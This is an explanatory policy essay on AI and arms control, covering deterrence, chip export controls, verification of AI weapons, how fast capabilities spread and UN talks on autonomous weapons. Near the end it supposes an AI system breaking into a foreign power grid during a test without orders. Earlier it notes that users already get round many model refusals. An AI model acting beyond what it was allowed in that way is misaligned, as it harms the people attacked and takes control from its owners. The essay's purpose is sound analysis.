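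Some of the quicker remedies make an accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a threatened country might give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" system that launches automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Launch on warning leaves little time to discover a mistake. Around 1980 a caller woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States. He was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, but a country that fears losing its missiles in ten minutes has a strong reason to refuse.

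A country might also attack a rival to stop it from gaining the lead in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such an attack less likely by convincing other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain that advantage, and whether it would use it to threaten other countries' survival.

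Because of those doubts, partial reassurance can be enough to remove a rival's reason to attack. Suppose the rival puts each of the three chances at 50%, which makes the chance of domination 12.5%. If a preventive attack would certainly work and would do the rival a tenth as much harm as domination, the rival has reason to attack when the chance of domination is above 10%. Lowering its estimate of American hostility from 50% to 30% would reduce the chance of domination to 7.5%.

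Promises alone may not achieve this, since an aggressive government would make the same ones. An expensive gesture of goodwill doesn't help much either. Suppose a government spends 30 on one and would gain 100 by exploiting its lead. The 30 is gone whatever it does next, so it still gains 100 by breaking its word. Patell and Guest consider a deposit more promising if the government forfeits it only by breaking its word. A deposit of 150 would turn the gain of 100 into a net loss of 50.

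The deposit has to be worth more than the leader would gain by cheating, which could be enormous, and a dominant country might take it back. Pimpale proposes using military technology as the deposit, such as older missile designs or the files needed to run an advanced AI model. If the leader cheated, its rival would receive the technology and could rebuild its ability to retaliate. That could deter a country too rich to care about losing money.

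Even a sincere promise may not outlast the government that made it. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave. If the models reliably refused to help dominate another country, a new president could not easily use them to do it. But users can already get round many refusals, and a rival could not easily rule out that the United States was running a different model in a secret data centre.

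Other countries can check hardware more easily than intentions. Nobody could hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and Pimpale thinks an effective missile defence would take three to five years to build. If a country that had chosen not to build one changed its mind, its rivals would therefore have years of warning. They might get no warning of better software because, as Winter-Levy points out, the United States could suddenly get much more out of the intelligence it already collects without other countries knowing.

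## Can AI-enabled weapons be controlled as they get cheaper?

Governments probably can't keep cheap AI-enabled weapons scarce. Nuclear agreements could focus on scarce materials, but these weapons have no comparable ingredient. They are also hard to inspect, because inspectors can't see the software inside a drone or a hacking tool the way they can count interceptors in orbit. Governments can still delay the spread of the most capable models, keep explosives away from small groups and agree on how armies use autonomous weapons.

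### Where governments could intervene

Governments can control an ingredient most easily when few people make it, inspectors can see it and civilians have little use for it.

| Point of control | Is it scarce? | Can inspectors see it? | Is it separate from civilian use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, few factories make them | Yes in a large data centre, no in a suitcase | No |
| Large models | Only until someone publishes or steals a copy | No | No |
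| Drone parts | No | Rarely | No |
| Explosives | For small groups, partly; for states, no | Sometimes | Mostly |
| Conduct in use | Does not apply | Sometimes, after an attack | Yes |

Drone parts fail all three tests. Explosives do better, but controls on them work mainly against small groups. A Shahed carries about 50 kilograms of explosives, so 6,000 launches in a month use about 300 tonnes, which a state with an arms industry can easily make. A group without a factory has to buy, steal or mix its explosives. European Union law has barred the public from buying concentrated ammonium nitrate since 2021, and a 1991 treaty, negotiated after the Lockerbie bombing, requires manufacturers to add a detectable chemical to plastic explosives. These controls do nothing against cyberattacks, and the screening of DNA orders is only a partial equivalent for biological weapons.

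### The dispute over chips

American policy has relied heavily on controlling chip exports. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China. In January 2025 it announced a broader framework that divided countries into tiers and covered exports of trained models. Within four months, under a new president, the department said it would withdraw the framework. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

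The case for controlling chips is that training a leading model takes a great many of them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. An H200 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If a company achieved 40% of that speed, it would need to run about 32,000 chips for 90 days to reach the threshold. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $1 billion, and the building that held them would be hard to hide.

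Gupta and Reddie argue that this approach reflects an "LLM Mirage", the mistaken belief that the risk from an AI system depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. Chinese companies trained the large language models Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with American export rules. The models that guide Ukrainian drones are so small that the rules hardly affect them. Restricting them would require rules that cover hardware one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200 chip, including many gaming graphics cards.

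They also blame the policy's instability on American officials' failure to define the "weaponization" of AI. Without a definition, opponents of the rules could argue about the burden on industry and did not have to show that a particular danger was small.

Much of this dispute arises because the two sides have different weapons in mind. Gupta and Reddie are right that limits on chips do almost nothing about drone guidance. But the evidence on cyberattacks since they wrote in January 2026 supports the other side. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's newest models took over a hardened network that an older model had failed to take over. A government worried about hacking therefore has good reason to care who can train the largest models. Gupta and Reddie accept that computing power matters, but they object to using it as a substitute for testing what a model can do.

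### Could inspectors verify a rule about effects?

Gupta and Reddie would define weaponization by intent and capability. An AI system would qualify if someone deliberately used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain a military advantage, or if it could already do either, whatever its developer intended. A system that greatly reduced the skill, time or money needed for an attack would also qualify. A crop-monitoring model would not qualify if it needed substantial retraining to recognise military targets.

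One proposal is to apply the definition through a set of tests that evaluators would keep up to date. A test of a hacking model would measure how quickly the model finds a flaw and how often its attack works. A test of drone guidance would measure how well the system recognises targets when its sensors are degraded or an enemy is jamming it. Evaluators would also record the hardware they used. If they found that ordinary chips were enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to update its export thresholds.

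This could work for licensing within one country. A company that wants permission to sell a model has a reason to submit it, and the government can punish it for submitting a fake. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers might tune their models to the tests and that a central testing body could become a bottleneck. Their definition may also be too broad, because almost any useful military software gives its owner some advantage.

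The boundary would also move as AI got cheaper. Suppose retraining the crop model to find tanks costs $1 million this year and $10,000 in three years. A modification that was once substantial would then be easy, and evaluators would have to reconsider the same model even though farmers were already using it.

An agreement between rivals would be much harder to check. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, say AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what a model does by examining its internal parts, but their methods do not yet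 produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

Random inspections can detect banned hardware but may miss banned software. If 500 of a country's 10,000 drones carry banned hardware, inspectors who examine 60 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 500. But the owner can remove banned software before the inspectors arrive and reinstall it after they leave.

A software update alone could make the guidance modules on Ukrainian drones illegal under some proposed rules. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. A pilot who picks out a tank on a screen before the software takes over has selected the target. If an update lets the software pick out the tank itself, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon with no change to its camera, computer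 or explosive.

After an attack, investigators can establish some effects, such as who died and what burned. It is harder to find out whether a person approved the target, and according to A News, public information often doesn't settle the question. Armies could keep tamper-resistant logs, like the flight recorders on aircraft. But few armies would hand their logs to an enemy, because the logs would show how they find and choose targets.

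### How long a head start lasts

A company's limits on access to its best model lose much of their value once an equally capable model is available to download.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the power needed falls eightfold in two years, so a developer could match a model that took 10^26 calculations with 1.25 × 10^25. Their uncertainty range is 5 to 14 months, so the two-year fall could be anywhere from threefold to 28-fold. A government that regulates models above a threshold of computing power would have to keep lowering it to cover the same capability, and each reduction would bring in more ordinary research.

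Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that downloadable models trailed closed ones by roughly a year in late 2024 and by about three months in October 2025, although it used different measures. AISI's more recent estimate for hacking ability is four to seven months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If AISI's estimate holds, a downloadable model with similar hacking skills could appear between January and April 2027, and its developer could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

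Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that trying to prevent the spread of AI capabilities altogether is the wrong response to misuse. As costs fall, controls would have to reach more and more ordinary computers. She recommends using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a leading developer first achieves a capability and when it becomes widely available.

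A delay helps only if defenders use the time, and it helps more the sooner they start. Suppose a country has 10,000 vulnerable organisations and can secure 1,500 a month. With a six-month delay, it can protect 9,000 if it starts at once but only 4,500 if it starts three months late. In the second case, chip controls that extended the delay by two months would let it protect another 3,000.

Six months would be enough for some defences. Software companies can repair a serious flaw in that time, and Ukraine needed about two months to improve its defence against jet drones. New vaccines and PAC-3 interceptors have taken longer, so governments have to start work on the slowest defences before a dangerous model exists.

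Limiting access can also keep a model from small companies and hospitals that need it for defence, and anyone who steals the model gets it before the delay ends. Toner's argument therefore supports temporary limits only if developers give defenders early access and protect their models from theft.

### Inspection that reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that agreements can fail even when both sides would gain from a limit. Each side needs to see enough of the other's weapons to know that it is complying, but the same access may show an enemy what to attack. If no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe, the two sides keep arming.

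Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. By their count, these rivalries accounted for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had reason to worry about what inspectors might reveal. In January 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services.

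Drone factories present the same difficulty. Suppose a country makes drones in ten secret workshops, one of which hides a banned production line. Inspectors would have to visit eight workshops to have an 80% chance of finding it. If the country reveals only three addresses because it fears missile strikes, the chance falls to 30%. The agreement can therefore fail even if neither side plans to cheat.

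Showing a cyberweapon to an inspector can make it useless, because the other side can then fix the software flaw the weapon exploits. A government that let inspectors search its hacking tools for banned ones would therefore risk losing the permitted ones too. An inspector who examined a drone's targeting model might also learn how to hide from the drone.

Better technology could let inspectors check a model while revealing less about it. A sealed computer might run an agreed test and show only whether the model passed, much as a neutron detector can identify a missile without revealing the design of its warhead. Both sides would still have to trust the computer, and the inspector would need proof that the tested model was the one the army used.

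In "Dual Use Deception" (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask which technologies create this problem. They consider how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the technology is integrated into armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely to catch a violation when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes more military and commercial secrets when the technology is widely integrated. Agreement is therefore hardest when a technology is both widely integrated and hard to identify as military or civilian.

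On this theory, the Shahed is easier to control than a small FPV drone. Civilians have no use for a long-range drone packed with explosive. Rivals could conceivably limit such drones by range, as the 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. But Russia has little reason to agree while it is using Shaheds against Ukraine. An FPV drone can share its frame, motors and camera with one used for racing or filming, so inspectors would have to search ordinary workshops.

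Software is even harder to control. A model that searches for flaws to repair them does almost the same work as one that searches for flaws to exploit them. Banks, hospitals and armies may all use the same model, and an inspector with full access could see the secrets of each. The theory still allows for some agreements on software. For example, two governments could promise not to attack hospitals, because the victim of a violation would know about it without inspecting anything, although it might not know whom to blame.

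### Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The treaty's members then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to negotiate binding rules.

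Proposals to control autonomous weapons differed widely in their timetables. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol to an existing treaty. The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted to open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

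The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The members chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the members had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

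The treaty works by consensus, so one country can block a decision that all the others support. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's objections over procedure also got several formal meetings cancelled. The campaign group Lex International also counts India among the main opponents, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. Ukraine, which depends on drones for its survival, was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

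The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but the resolution doesn't bind anyone. Its disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023. Russia and India voted against it, and China and Israel abstained, according to the United Nations record. Support was 161 votes in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*), 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) and 163 in October 2026, by the ICRC's count. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

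Support for the resolutions has barely changed, but their demands have grown. In 2023 the committee asked the secretary-general for a report, and in 2026 it called for negotiations. That suggests most governments would accept a treaty, though the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join. Downloadable models will probably match today's best closed models well before the experts' two years end.

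### Bans, rules on use, export controls and incident channels

Governments can combine these measures, which differ in how much they depend on a rival's cooperation.

| Measure | Does it need the rival's consent? | What can others check? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a weapon | Yes | Factories and stocks, if the weapon looks distinctive | Owners can change software in minutes |
| Rule on use | To bind the rival, yes | Conduct after an attack | Evidence of who chose the target is often missing |
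| Export control | No | Shipments | Common parts and copied files |
| Incident channel | Yes | Whether the other side answers | Does not stop a deliberate attack |

Countries that want a ban could negotiate one outside the Geneva process, as they did with landmines. A ban may influence even countries that reject it. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stocks, according to WGCU. A ban can also lose members when they feel threatened. By early 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, had withdrawn from the landmine treaty. A country that feels threatened may be similarly tempted to leave a ban on autonomous weapons so that it can use cheap drones.

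Blinding lasers are a more hopeful precedent, since governments agreed by consensus to ban them in 1995, but few armies depended on them then. Autonomous drones have already been used, though not on a large scale, according to activists quoted in Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A ban would be easier to agree on before armies build their plans around such weapons.

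The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and restricting how the rest are used. An army could limit a weapon to tanks and radars, for example, or to a small area for half an hour. Commanders can enforce such limits on their own troops without revealing anything to an enemy. A rival would be less sure that the limits were being followed, but investigators could still find a pattern if a weapon supposedly limited to tanks repeatedly killed people far from any tank.

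Nuclear weapons are the most obvious place for a rule that keeps people in control. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United Nations lists six of the nine countries with nuclear weapons among those against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. These countries do not necessarily want machines to launch missiles. President Biden, for example, had agreed with President Xi in 2024 that people should keep control of that decision.

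Kimball says the principle still lacks agreed definitions and any way to hold governments to it. He proposes automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, and he also proposes regular reports and independent audits. The audits would run into the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because a nuclear power will not let outsiders examine its command system closely enough to learn how to disable it.

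Export controls raise an attacker's costs without needing its agreement. Suppose $10,000 of a Shahed's $35,000 price goes on imported electronics, and sanctions force Russia to pay smugglers twice as much for them. The drone then costs $45,000, or 29% more. For the 6,473 that Russia launched in October 2026, that would add about $65 million. Such controls are worthwhile, but AI guidance changes a typical FPV pilot's cost per hit by a much larger proportion.

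Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal AI arms control, because governments are still working out how they want to use the technology. They point to Cold War confidence-building measures, which aimed to reduce danger through openness and cooperation rather than limits on weapons. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, even though they kept building missiles.

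The United States and China took a similar step after President Trump met President Xi in September 2026. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These arrangements let the two governments talk but do not limit either side's weapons.

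An incident channel would be most useful if an AI system did something its owner had not ordered, such as breaking into a foreign power grid during a test. The owner could admit the mistake and help stop the intrusion before the victim retaliated. The owner could also lie, so the victim would still need its own evidence. The channel also fails if one side refuses to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs.
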